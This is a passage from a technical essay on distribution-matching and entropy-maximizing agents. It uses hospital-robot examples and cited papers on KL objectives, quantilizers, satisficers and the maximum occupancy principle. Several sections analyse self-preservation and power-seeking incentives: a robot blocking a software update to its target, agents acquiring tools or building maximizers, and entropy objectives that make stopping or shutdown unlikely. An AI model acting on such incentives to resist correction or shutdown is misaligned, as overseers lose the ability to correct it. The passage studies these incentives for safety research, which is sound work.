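| 80% | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.470 | 0.693 | −0.223 |

While the door is broken, the robot behaves just like a maximizer of the shadow reward. After the repair, an agent that kept this reward would go north every day and be no closer to the managers' target than before. The matcher would go north on 80% of days, and its shadow reward would become zero for both corridors. The shadow reward therefore depends on the environment as well as the goal. It also exaggerates the value of anything new, because it leaves out the divergence from current behaviour.

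Research on reinforcement learning with concave objectives offers support for both answers to whether the agent has a fixed reward function. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, were concerned that adding an entropy term abandons the utility axioms that originally justified reward maximization. They proved that the optimal policy for any concave objective over state-action frequencies is also optimal for one fixed reward, and concluded that the agent is still optimal "in the axiomatic utility theory sense". Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, proved a result that seems to contradict this: for some of these objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. This can happen when the objective is entropy, because it may have no deterministic optimal policy, while every fixed reward has at least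 one.

Husain and colleagues show that the matcher's policy is among the best for some reward. This is compatible with the result of Zahavy and colleagues, who show that the reward may have other best policies that are bad for the original objective. They conclude that knowing the final reward is not enough to recover the policy. This considerably weakens the reply to the independence objection, because the reward doesn't explain why the agent breaks ties in exactly the right proportions.

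The ties are exact when the objective rewards action entropy. In the earlier control-as-inference example with the faulty door, adding minus the logarithm of each action's probability raises the average reward of trying north from −0.916 to −0.511, and that of trying south from −1.609 to −0.511. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) explains this as a game in which an imaginary opponent lowers the reward of any action that the agent takes more often than a reference policy would. At equilibrium the agent is indifferent between its actions. On this reading, randomizing hedges against errors in the reward, and the agent's average reward never falls below its regularized score as long as the opponent's changes stay within a certain set.

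### Learning from a moving reward

Algorithms for these objectives use the shadow reward, but they have to keep recalculating it. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (2021) defines the shadow reward as the derivative of the objective with respect to how often the agent takes each action in each state. For reverse KL, this derivative is log p* − log q, up to a constant.

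The method in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) can optimize objectives such as KL divergence to a given distribution of states. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often the agent visits each state, computes the reward from those frequencies, finds a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward, and mixes the new policy into the old ones with a small weight. If the hospital robot starts at 50% north, the reward is 0.470 for north and −0.916 for south, so the new policy is to go north every day. If the mixture overshoots to 90% north, the reward becomes −0.118 for north and 0.693 for south, so the next policy is to go south every day. For smooth objectives, Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture gets within any margin ε of the best score after a number of rounds roughly proportional to (1/ε) log(1/ε).

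The algorithm returns the mixture, so at the start of each run the agent draws one of the collected policies and follows it to the end. In a single run, it therefore usually acts like an ordinary agent maximizing one of the earlier rewards. Only the state frequencies across many runs are close to the target. A single randomized policy with the same state frequencies also exists. The objective does not distinguish it from the mixture, although the two could look very different in a single run.

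Zahavy and colleagues generalize the scheme into a game between one player that sets rewards and another that learns to maximize them. They show that the game includes several existing methods, including imitation learning by KL matching. The learner can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so a distribution-matching agent can be built entirely from reward-maximizing components, with a reward that changes as the agent's behaviour changes.

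### Planning over time

Breaking independence often leads to inconsistent plans: the agent intends to do one thing later and prefers something else when the time comes. An agent that matches a target over complete trajectories avoids this because of the chain rule of KL divergence:

KL(q || p*) = sum over steps of the average, under q, of the divergence between the actual and target probabilities for that step, given everything that has happened so far

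The remaining divergence from any state therefore obeys a Bellman recursion, the kind of equation that dynamic programming solves:

remaining divergence = minimum over action probabilities of [divergence of the next step + average remaining divergence afterwards]

Ordinary dynamic programming assumes that the loss at each step depends only on states and actions. Here it also depends on the policy, so Kárný and Molnárová had to prove a more general version. That version holds because the probability of reaching a state doesn't depend on decisions made after reaching it. Once the robot has chosen a corridor, what that choice adds to the divergence is fixed and can't affect which later choices are best. So although the robot prefers to draw its corridor at random, it has no reason to draw again after seeing the result.

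The guarantee depends on what the target covers. Suppose roadworks force the robot north on half of all days and leave it free to choose on the other half. If the target covers only the corridor, 80% north and 20% south, the best plan is to go north on 60% of the free days, since 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80%. But a robot that waits until a free day and then applies the 80/20 target to free days alone will go north on 80% of them. It will then go north on 90% of all days, which is 0.037 nats from the target. To keep to its plan on a free day, the robot has to take into account what would have happened if there had been roadworks.

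With a target over complete trajectories, the robot reaches the same decision whether it plans the night before or on the day. For example, the managers could give a probability of 0.5 to "forced, north", 0.3 to "free, north" and 0.2 to "free, south". The target's conditional probabilities on a free day are then 60% for north and 40% for south, whenever the robot plans. The roadworks are a simple case of a wider problem with objectives that depend only on overall frequencies. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, 2020) notes that dynamic programming no longer works for concave objectives of this kind and searches directly over policies instead.

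Having a fixed reward function also depends on using KL. In *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, Kungurtsev and Russo (2026) replace KL with the Tsallis divergence, a generalization that can make the agent more or less sensitive to rare events. The Tsallis divergence of a whole is the sum of the divergences of its parts plus a term that multiplies them together. How much a mismatch matters at one step then depends on the mismatches at other steps, so a single backward pass no longer finds the best policy, and Kungurtsev and Russo have to repeat the pass until the result converges. A related reason for choosing KL, given by Kárný and Molnárová, is that other divergences of the same general type can make an agent's decisions in one task depend on an unrelated task it is solving at the same time.

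### Protecting the target

If an agent plans consistently, it judges its future behaviour by its present target, so it has a reason to prevent changes to that target. Omohundro expected almost any goal-seeking system to tend to resist such changes.

Suppose the hospital plans a software update that would make the robot split its trips 50/50 for the next ten days, and the robot can permit or block it. The present target gives both actions equal probability and sets the share of trips north at 80% in either case. If the robot blocks the update, it can keep matching the target exactly. If it permits the update, it will diverge from the target by 0.223 nats a day, or 2.231 nats in all. The best policy gives permitting a weight of exp(−2.231) ≈ 0.107 and blocking a weight of 1, so the robot permits the update with a probability of about 10%. The probability would be 44% for a one-day update and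 about two in ten billion for a hundred-day update.

In this example the robot already matches its target perfectly, so no extra capability could improve its score, but the update could still lower it. The shadow reward is zero for every trajectory, so it wrongly predicts that the robot is indifferent to the update. The loss comes entirely from the other term of the formula, the divergence from current behaviour, which is negligible for small changes but not for large ones.

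The calculation assumes that the robot can predict how the update will affect its later trips, and that the target calls for 80% north even after an update. If the managers had written a 50/50 split into the target for the days following an update, permitting the update would cause no divergence, and the robot would permit it half the time. An ordinary reward function can include a similar exception, so this advantage isn't unique to matching.

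### How far the label fits

A distribution matcher has a fixed goal but not, in general, a fixed reward function. "Reward maximizer in disguise" accurately describes how it plans and, allowing for ties, its final behaviour in one unchanging environment. The phrase is wrong about how the agent ranks lotteries and what it would do if its options changed. Arguments about reward maximizers therefore still apply to distribution matchers if they use only consistent planning towards a stable goal, as the argument about protecting the target does. Arguments that rely on an optimal deterministic policy, or on averaging fixed numbers over outcomes, need to be rechecked with the entropy term included.

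These differences shrink as the target becomes sharper. Kárný and Molnárová prove that a matching problem can approximate any ordinary reward problem with a finite expected loss arbitrarily closely. The target is again a baseline distribution multiplied by exp(r/T) and rescaled. The matcher's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most T times the KL divergence from the maximizer's behaviour to the baseline. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and an even baseline, a matcher takes the worse action 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about once in 22,000 times at 0.1. A matcher with a sharp enough target would do whatever a reward maximizer would do to avoid being switched off, and almost as reliably.

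## Bounded log-rewards and when the agent has had enough

When outcomes are discrete, no log-reward can be above zero, because no probability can exceed one. For the hospital robot with the 80/20 target, the highest log-reward is −0.223, for a trip north. Log-rewards have no lower limit. An outcome with a target probability of one in a million has a log-reward of −13.8, and one in a trillion gives −27.6. To set a lower limit, a designer has to give every outcome a target probability of at least ε, which keeps all log-rewards between log ε and 0.

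The upper limit disappears for continuous quantities, such as the robot's stopping position, because the target is then a probability density, which can be greater than one. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a density of 3.99 at its centre, so stopping there has a log-reward of 1.38. Measured in centimetres, the same curve has a density of 0.0399 and a log-reward of −3.22 at its centre. The sign of a log-density means little by itself because it depends on the units. Changing the units doesn't affect reverse KL, because log p* and log q shift equally and the shifts cancel. Reverse KL is never below zero, for densities as well as probabilities.

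This limit on the divergence, not the limit on the log-reward, can leave an agent with nothing more to gain. An agent with the evidence objective has the same log-rewards, but it always gains from making the most likely outcome more certain.

### What a new capability is worth

Let K be the lowest divergence the agent can reach with its present abilities. Suppose a new tool adds to those abilities without taking any away, and lowers the best divergence to K′. Since K′ can't be negative,

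value of the tool = K − K′ ≤ K

The combined gain from all future tools has the same limit, because they all reduce the same K. For the robot with the faulty door, K is 0.223 nats. Repairing the door reduces K to zero. The agent is then satiated, meaning that no further capability, such as a master key, a spare battery or a second robot, would improve its objective.

The argument assumes that the target stays fixed and that getting the tool doesn't worsen the agent's match to it. But a target over complete trajectories also covers the steps the agent takes to get the tool. If a satiated agent takes those steps more often than the target specifies, it moves away from the target, so it has a reason not to get the tool.

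K includes foreseeable losses. If the robot has a 5% chance of breaking down tomorrow and the target doesn't allow for that, K is above zero and protection against the breakdown has some value. As the software update example showed, protection can be worth a great deal even to an agent that is doing well now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar point about an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one but particularly wants the power to avoid a few very bad ones. Log-rewards have this shape whenever the target spreads most of its probability fairly evenly and makes a few outcomes very unlikely.

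### A target of 99%

Bounding an agent's utility does not make it stop seeking more. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still ranks above one with a probability of 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success slightly more likely, that plan has the highest expected utility.

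Now suppose the delivery robot's target is 99% successful deliveries and 1% failures. The table compares this robot with a maximizer that gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Successful deliveries | Expected utility | Reverse KL from the 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.0039 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.0067 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.0101 |

The maximizer prefers each row to the one above it, while the matcher prefers 99% to any other success rate and ranks 100% below 98%. If the matcher succeeded 99.9% of the time, it would lower its divergence by failing nine more deliveries in every thousand.

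The entropy term keeps the agent from going to 100%. Going from 99% to 100% would raise the expected log-reward by 0.046 nats but remove all 0.056 nats of entropy. Hafner and colleagues give this as one interpretation of the entropy term, which stops optimization before the agent reaches a single best point.

If a hospital robot lost blood samples on purpose to keep its average down to 99%, that would usually be a defect. Someone who asks for 99% reliability almost certainly means *at least* 99%. Millidge and colleagues accept that matching gets less reward than maximizing in simple, unchanging tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration may compensate in more complex and changing ones. That defence doesn't help much here, since the robot learns little by losing samples on purpose. The designer can ask for 99.9999% instead, but this also moves the point at which the robot stops seeking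 more capability.

### How the incentive fades

Divergence is at its minimum when the agent matches the target, so its slope there is zero. For small mismatches it grows with the square of the error:

KL(q || p*) ≈ ½ × sum over outcomes of (q − p*)² / p*

A robot that succeeds 98.9% of the time, a tenth of a percentage point short of its target, has a divergence of 0.000049 nats. That is about an eightieth of the divergence at 98%, for a tenth of the error. (The approximation is rough at 98%, where the robot fails twice as often as the target specifies. It gives 0.0051 instead of 0.0039.)

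Starting from 50% reliability, one more percentage point is worth 0.046 nats to the matcher. From 90% it is worth 0.023, and from 98% only 0.0039. For the maximizer, every percentage point is worth 0.01 units of utility. Suppose each added point carries a fixed penalty of 0.005, in nats for the matcher and in utility for the maximizer. The matcher then stops at about 98.4%, while the maximizer continues to 100%. A large enough penalty would stop the maximizer too, but the matcher eventually stops even without one.

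A small divergence also limits how far the results can differ from what the designer specified. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between q and p* by at most the square root of KL/2. At 0.0039 nats, the limit is 4.4 percentage points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses this inequality to bound how much an update to an AI agent can change its expected rewards. The limit applies only to events that the target covers. If the target mentions only whether deliveries succeed, the robot could be fully satiated while blocking fire exits.

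### Why an agent might never reach satiation

Many targets are unreachable. The robot at the loading bay had a target with nearly all its probability on safe crossings, and its best policy was still 2.76 nats away. With the same target, a device that prevents collisions could reduce that gap by up to 2.76 nats. Hafner and colleagues describe an agent in this position as settling into a niche, a stable pattern of behaviour that its environment allows. The agent has found the best policy available, but it would still gain from having more options.

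An agent that is almost at its target keeps reducing the divergence until none is left or the downsides of reducing it further outweigh the gains. Arbital raises this concern about agents designed to have a low impact on the world, which could behave strangely if they drive their impact as close to zero as possible. It contrasts this with "mild optimization", in which the agent does a reasonable job and stops.

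Small divergences also add up over repeated steps. A robot with 98% reliability is only 0.0039 nats from its target on one delivery, but 3.9 nats over 1,000 deliveries. Suppose a calibration tool would raise its reliability to 99%, and the target makes fetching the tool and leaving it equally probable. The robot fetches the tool 50.1% of the time with one delivery ahead, 60% with 100, and 98% with 1,000. An incentive too small to notice in a short test can therefore largely determine what the robot does in a long deployment.

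A less detailed target can prevent this. Suppose the target specifies only a 99% probability that at least 970 of the 1,000 deliveries succeed. A robot with 98% reliability reaches 970 about 98.7% of the time, so its total divergence is below 0.001 nats and the tool is worth almost nothing. But targets on totals are harder to plan for, as in the roadworks example.

With a sharp target, the agent goes back to maximizing. If the target is 99.9999% success, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time is 0.082 nats away on each delivery, and it keeps gaining from extra reliability until it fails only once in a million deliveries. If the target rules out failure entirely, the divergence is infinite at any reliability below 100%. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove a general version of this result for active inference agents that know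 how their environment works and can observe it fully. As the target concentrates on the most rewarding states, the action sequences that minimize divergence also maximize expected reward. In this limit, the standard active inference algorithm is optimal only when planning one step ahead, while a recursive version is optimal over any finite number of steps.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) gives some indication of how a target's sharpness affects behaviour. Agents were trained to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some had "hard" targets, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" targets that spread it out. With a separate target for each step, all ten hard-target agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, while the soft-target agents sometimes missed it even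 after most of their learning. When the only target was the final one, however, the soft-target agents spent slightly more time at the goal, 15% against 14.2%. These results aren't good evidence of satiation, because the agents also sought information about their environment, and Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to agents giving too much probability to plans that contained wrong moves.

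A trained system may not have the objective its designers wrote down. *BioBlue* (2025) found that language models appear to balance several bounded goals at first, but over long interactions their behaviour shifts towards maximizing a single measure without limit. Those models had not been trained to match a distribution over outcomes in the tasks, so the result has little bearing on the mathematics of satiation, but it is a reason to test for satiation over long runs.

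### Do satisficers become maximizers?

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, so if the satisficer has any acceptable plan, becoming a maximizer is acceptable too. Becoming a maximizer may also be much simpler than working out a complicated plan.

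A comment on Armstrong's post gives a case where becoming a maximizer is the only acceptable plan. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9 because 9 is enough, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and so expect 9 on average, so Sally has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet her threshold. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer that chooses complete plans in advance could plan to turn down the 9, and that the example depends on an ambiguous definition of satisficing.

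Armstrong's later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), explains that satisficers are vulnerable because their approval of a plan never falls as its expected utility rises, so they approve of whatever a maximizer would do. He contrasts them with agents whose approval rises and then falls, such as one that wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. These agents don't generally have a reason to become maximizers.

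The robot with the 99% target is of this second type, since its score rises up to 99% reliability and falls after that. Replacing itself with a maximizer that succeeds 99.99% of the time would raise its divergence from zero to 0.0095 nats. Armstrong's original argument therefore fails for a matcher that has reached its target.

But the protection is weak over a short period. If the target makes replacement and non-replacement equally probable and only one delivery remains, the robot still replaces itself 49.8% of the time. Over 1,000 deliveries, the loss grows to 9.5 nats and the probability of replacement falls to about one in 13,000. A long horizon therefore makes the robot safer here, whereas in the calibration example it gave the robot a stronger reason to acquire a tool.

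A matcher that falls short of its target may still have a strong reason to build a maximizer. Suppose the robot alone succeeds only 50% of the time, but could build a maximizer that succeeds 99.99% of the time. Using the maximizer for just over 98% of deliveries and doing the rest itself would meet its 99% target exactly. Armstrong acknowledges that his own design has this weakness, since it doesn't rule out mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one. The robot's target covers only success and failure, so this mixture matches it as well as a robot that reaches 99% by being moderately careful on every trip. A more detailed target could make building a maximizer improbable, but the designer would have to anticipate that possibility.

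A different objection, from one commenter, was that an agent trying to keep its expected utility within a range might gather unlimited resources to become more certain of staying there. The reply was that the expectation already includes uncertainty. If an agent thinks it has a 90% chance of success, and allows a little for faulty sensors or bad estimates, it has an 89% chance.

For a matcher, this reply works for a single delivery but not for many. Suppose the robot thinks its reliability is equally likely to be 98% or 100%. Its chance of success on the next delivery is then 99%, which matches the target. Over 1,000 deliveries, however, it expects either about 20 failures or none, compared with about 10 under the target. Its divergence from the target over the whole period is 6.3 nats, so finding out its true reliability and correcting it could be worth up to that much.

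*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops the idea of a target range further. Its agents keep the expected totals of several measures within an acceptable set, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that achieve this. The paper describes active inference as another alternative to maximization, but calls the set of all probability distributions too wide for studying many aspects of such agents formally. A plain distribution matcher has no separate step for safety criteria, so the target has to include everything the designer cares about.

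### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), limits how strongly an agent can favour any action. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that reflects what a person would be likely to do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction, in proportion to their base probabilities. Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 10 times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

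Matching with a base policy is closely related to quantilization. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016), Taylor, writing as jessicata, considered an agent that maximizes a score minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy. The penalty is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter. Setting the parameter to 1 gives the KL penalty and the exponentiated-reward policy described earlier. Setting it to infinity penalizes only the largest proportional increase in any action's probability over the base, and the best policy is then a quantilizer.

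The difference matters for rare, high-scoring actions. Suppose the base gives "build a maximizer" a probability of one in a million, and its reward exceeds that of every other action by 20 times the temperature. The KL-penalized agent builds the maximizer 99.8% of the time, because the higher reward multiplies the odds of that action by e^20, or about 485 million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% builds it at most once in 10,000 times. MIRI gives this as an advantage of quantilizers over satisficers, because maximizing is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

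The quantilizer's restraint can also make it less useful. Taylor gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person would. If its base distribution comes from imitating people, that distribution rarely produces a correct solution, and the quantilizer will rarely find one either. The KL-penalized agent has more freedom to solve the puzzle, but may use methods that no person would.

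Quantilizers have their own difficulty with long horizons. MIRI reports that they behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions in each of six rounds can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to decisions over many steps by replacing the unknown cost of each action with an unknown penalty in the reward and choosing a policy for the whole problem.

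## How the entropy term can reward survival and open options

In the examples so far, the entropy term mostly limited what the agent did. It kept the robot with the 99% target from perfecting its deliveries and the corridor robot from going north every day. The term can also give an agent a reason to keep going, even if nothing else in its objective does, because an agent that has stopped has only one possible future and so no entropy.

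### Ten choices and no reward

Suppose the hospital robot has no reward except the entropy bonus. It can stop now, or it can continue and make ten choices, each between two corridors. Stopping gives one trajectory, and continuing gives 2^10, or 1,024. Entropy is highest when all 1,025 trajectories have the same probability, so a robot that maximizes the bonus stops with a probability of 1/1025, or about 0.1%.

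Working backwards from the last choice gives the same answer. Each of the ten two-way choices adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats of entropy, so continuing is worth 6.93 nats and stopping is worth 0. The robot picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which is 1,024 for continuing and 1 for stopping. Every further two-way choice roughly halves the probability of stopping.

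The robot will also seek out more options. If fetching a master key adds ten two-way choices to the ten it already has, there are 1,048,576 routes with the key and 1,024 without it. The robot is then 1,024 times as likely to fetch the key as to leave it, even if none of the extra doors leads anywhere useful.

All this depends on counting each trajectory separately. If the objective covered only the robot's final location, and every route led to the same ward, there would be two outcomes, stopping or reaching the ward, and the robot would stop half the time.

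### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, build a whole theory of behaviour on this effect. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents try to occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as they can. Food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep moving. The return for a trajectory is

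return = −sum over steps t of γ^t × [α × log(policy's probability of the action) + β × log(environment's probability of the next state)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The weights α and β set how much reward the agent gets for variety in its own actions and in the environment's responses, respectively. Less probable actions and transitions receive more reward, and the average return is a discounted sum of action entropy and response entropy, weighted by α and β.

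Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from three requirements. A measure of occupancy must give rarer steps more weight, change smoothly with probability, and make the occupancy of a two-step path the sum of the occupancies of its steps. They prove that the only such measure is minus the logarithm of the probability, times a positive constant.

The best achievable value V of a state follows a recursion:

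V(state) = α × log of the sum, over available actions, of exp([β × response entropy + γ × average V of the next state] / α)

The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its term in that sum. An absorbing state, such as death, has a single action that leads back to the same state, so the recursion reduces to V = γV, and the only solution is zero. No state can have a lower value, because entropies are never negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always had nine moves with deterministic results would have a value of ln 9 / 0.01, or about 220 nats. The agent avoids death because of this difference, without any penalty for dying.

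If β is zero, this is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the discount, it is also the earlier control-as-inference problem with zero rewards, so these agents are closely related to the distribution matcher.

### Four rooms

Their main experiment compares three agents in a grid of four rooms, each five squares by five, with food in one corner of every room. An agent can stay where it is or move to any neighbouring square, so it has nine actions when it isn't next to a wall. It can store up to 100 units of energy. Each step uses one unit, a visit to the food restores 10 in the main comparison, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Episodes last up to 50,000 steps.

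The occupancy agent had weights of 1 for action entropy and 0 for response entropy. The reward agent got a reward of 1 for every step it was alive, plus a food reward about 100,000 times smaller to break ties. It chose a random action 45% of the time to make its behaviour more varied. The third agent was a random walker.

The random walker died before seeing much of the grid. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source. The occupancy agent stored energy, roamed all four rooms, and visited every square unless the food was very meagre. When its energy ran low, its behaviour became almost deterministic and it headed for food.

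The experiment shows that an agent with no reward at all can look after itself competently. It doesn't show that entropy keeps an agent alive better than a reward for living, because the experimenters set the reward agent's randomness at 45%, the highest level at which it still lived as long as the occupancy agent. When they shrank the energy store, the occupancy agent ate much more often, and when they enlarged it, the agent ignored food most of the time. Eating was purely a means, which is how Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to treat resources, but here the only final goal was having many futures.

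In another grid, the agent was a mouse chased by a cat, with one food source. The occupancy agent often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. Both mice manipulated the cat to get food, but the occupancy agent's next move was harder to predict.

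In a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent about at random, giving response entropy a positive weight β could draw agents to that room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food. In another example, an agent shared a grid with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined it. The fence was open about half the time with β at 0 and nearly always with β at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the pet's freedom adds to the agent's reward only while the pet moves unpredictably. If the pet walked the same route every day, it would add no entropy, and the agent would have no reason to let it out.

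### Absolute and relative entropy

The incentive to survive disappears if the objective rewards closeness to a base policy instead of randomness. In the ten-choice example, suppose the base policy stops half the time and otherwise chooses evenly at every junction. The robot can copy this policy exactly whether or not it stops, so stopping and continuing both have a value of zero, and the robot stops half the time.

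As a distribution matcher, the robot has a different target in each case. Rewarding absolute entropy corresponds to a uniform target over the 1,025 trajectories, which gives stopping a probability of 1/1025. In the other case the target is the base policy, which gives stopping a probability of 1/2 and each of the other trajectories 1/2048. Any one route through the corridors then has a log-reward 6.93 nats lower than stopping, which exactly cancels the entropy gained by continuing. The preference for survival therefore came from the target, which weighted all trajectories equally. The robot rewarded for absolute entropy is fully satiated in the earlier sense, with zero divergence, and still almost never stops, because its target gives stopping so little probability.

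Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make the same point about their recursion. With absolute entropy, each available action adds a term with weight 1, so states with more actions tend to have higher values. With relative entropy, the weights are the base policy's probabilities, which always sum to 1. They write that maximizing relative entropies therefore "provides no preference for states" with many accessible actions. Even a uniform base policy doesn't help, because it subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy. In the four rooms, an agent with only this objective behaved like the random walker and died quickly.

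An exception is easy to create by accident. Suppose the base policy splits its probability evenly between two actions at every step, including the ten steps after the robot has stopped, when the robot has only one action available. At each of those ten steps, the robot puts all its probability on an action that has probability one half under the base policy, so it loses 0.693 nats. The values in the table are in nats and exclude the choice between stopping and continuing.

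| Entropy term | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 6.93 | 1/1025 |
| Relative, base has one action after stopping | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Relative, base keeps two actions after stopping | −6.93 | 0 | 1/1025 |

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this variant recovers their own objective. They find it hard to justify, since the base policy would include actions the agent can't take. A programmer who uses one fixed list of actions for every state might include such actions without noticing.

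The opposite mistake, giving a dead agent actions that do nothing, would remove the survival drive from an agent with absolute entropy. If a dead agent in the four rooms had nine such actions, it could choose among them at random forever and reach the full 220 nats. Walls sometimes leave a living agent with fewer moves, so death would be the best state. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) argues similarly that the principle has a hidden constraint, because the apparent goal-directedness depends on a "survival instinct" implicit in how the modeller divides the system into actions and states.

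### Survival as a stated preference

A designer can also reward survival through the target alone, without an entropy bonus. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider an active inference agent whose target is uniform over all living states and gives dead ones a very low probability. The objective computes the divergence separately for each action sequence and then averages, so the agent gets no bonus for randomizing its choices. In a deterministic environment, only the log-reward remains, which is the same for all living states and much lower for dead ones. With an infinite discounted horizon, the agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive.

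*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the two routes to survival when the agent can't see everything. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. In the simpler version, each source has a 20% chance at each step of switching between full and empty. The agent learns whether a source is full only by going there, so it plans using its beliefs about both. It can store 30 units of energy, and a full source provides 15.

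The occupancy agent travelled between both food sources while it had more than about 15 units of energy and went straight for food when it had less. The active inference agent, whose target distribution was uniform except for a low probability of running out of energy, settled beside one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote could make it explore more by adding randomness to its choices, but it then died sooner. At the setting where the two agents had similar action entropy and lifespans, the occupancy agent switched between sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

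With less randomness, the active inference agent outlived the occupancy agent. An agent that values survival only for the future variety it allows will accept some risk of death to get variety now. Its drive to survive is therefore weaker than that of an agent whose target distribution nearly rules out death, but it still shapes most of the agent's behaviour when energy is short.

### Information and noise

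Entropy over observations, as opposed to actions, gives the agent a further incentive. Millidge and colleagues show that it contains a reward for information. If a hidden state of the world, such as whether a corridor is blocked, influences what the agent sees, then

entropy of observations = average entropy of observations once the hidden state is known + expected information gain

Information gain is how much the observations are expected to shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. (The paper prints both terms on the right with minus signs, but they should be positive.) A divergence objective rewards the left side, so it also rewards information gain. The evidence objective has no such term. Millidge and colleagues attribute curiosity to information gain, and contrast it with the action entropy in most reinforcement learning, which only makes the agent try things at random.

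But the objective rewards the first term on the right, which is noise, just as much. Suppose the robot thinks a corridor is 50% likely to be blocked. It can look at a sensor that shows whether the corridor is blocked, or at a faulty lamp that flickers on and off at random. Both readings have an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the target is uniform over readings, the robot has no preference between them, although only the sensor gives it any information. Active inference makes the robot prefer the sensor by including an ambiguity term, which subtracts the noise and leaves only the information gain.

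*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment with a similar choice. A machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display active, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. An agent that inspects can therefore simulate everything the display would have shown, but an agent that plays has no substitute for the answer it gave up, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later.

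Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent rewarded for surprising observations always chooses play, whatever its discount factor. In a separate five-state example, the optimal maximum occupancy policy performs the one informative action with probability only 1/3. Rewarding total undiscounted information gain does favour better exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds. So an entropy bonus can lead an agent to investigate its surroundings, but an agent with plenty of noise available may have little reason to.

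### Empowerment

Random noise doesn't satisfy an agent that seeks empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what it later observes. Formally, empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent could create between a sequence of actions and a later observation. Kiefer splits it into two parts:

empowerment = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of [entropy of the later observation − its average entropy once the actions are known]

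The first part rewards variety in outcomes, and the second penalizes variety the agent can't control. If the robot is at a junction where four routes lead reliably to four different wards, its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Its empowerment is zero if all four routes lead to the same ward, if it can only use the random chute, or if it is switched off. In a deterministic environment the second part vanishes, so empowerment is the highest entropy of outcomes the agent could produce. An agent in such an environment that matches a uniform target over all the outcomes it can reach has an outcome entropy equal to its empowerment.

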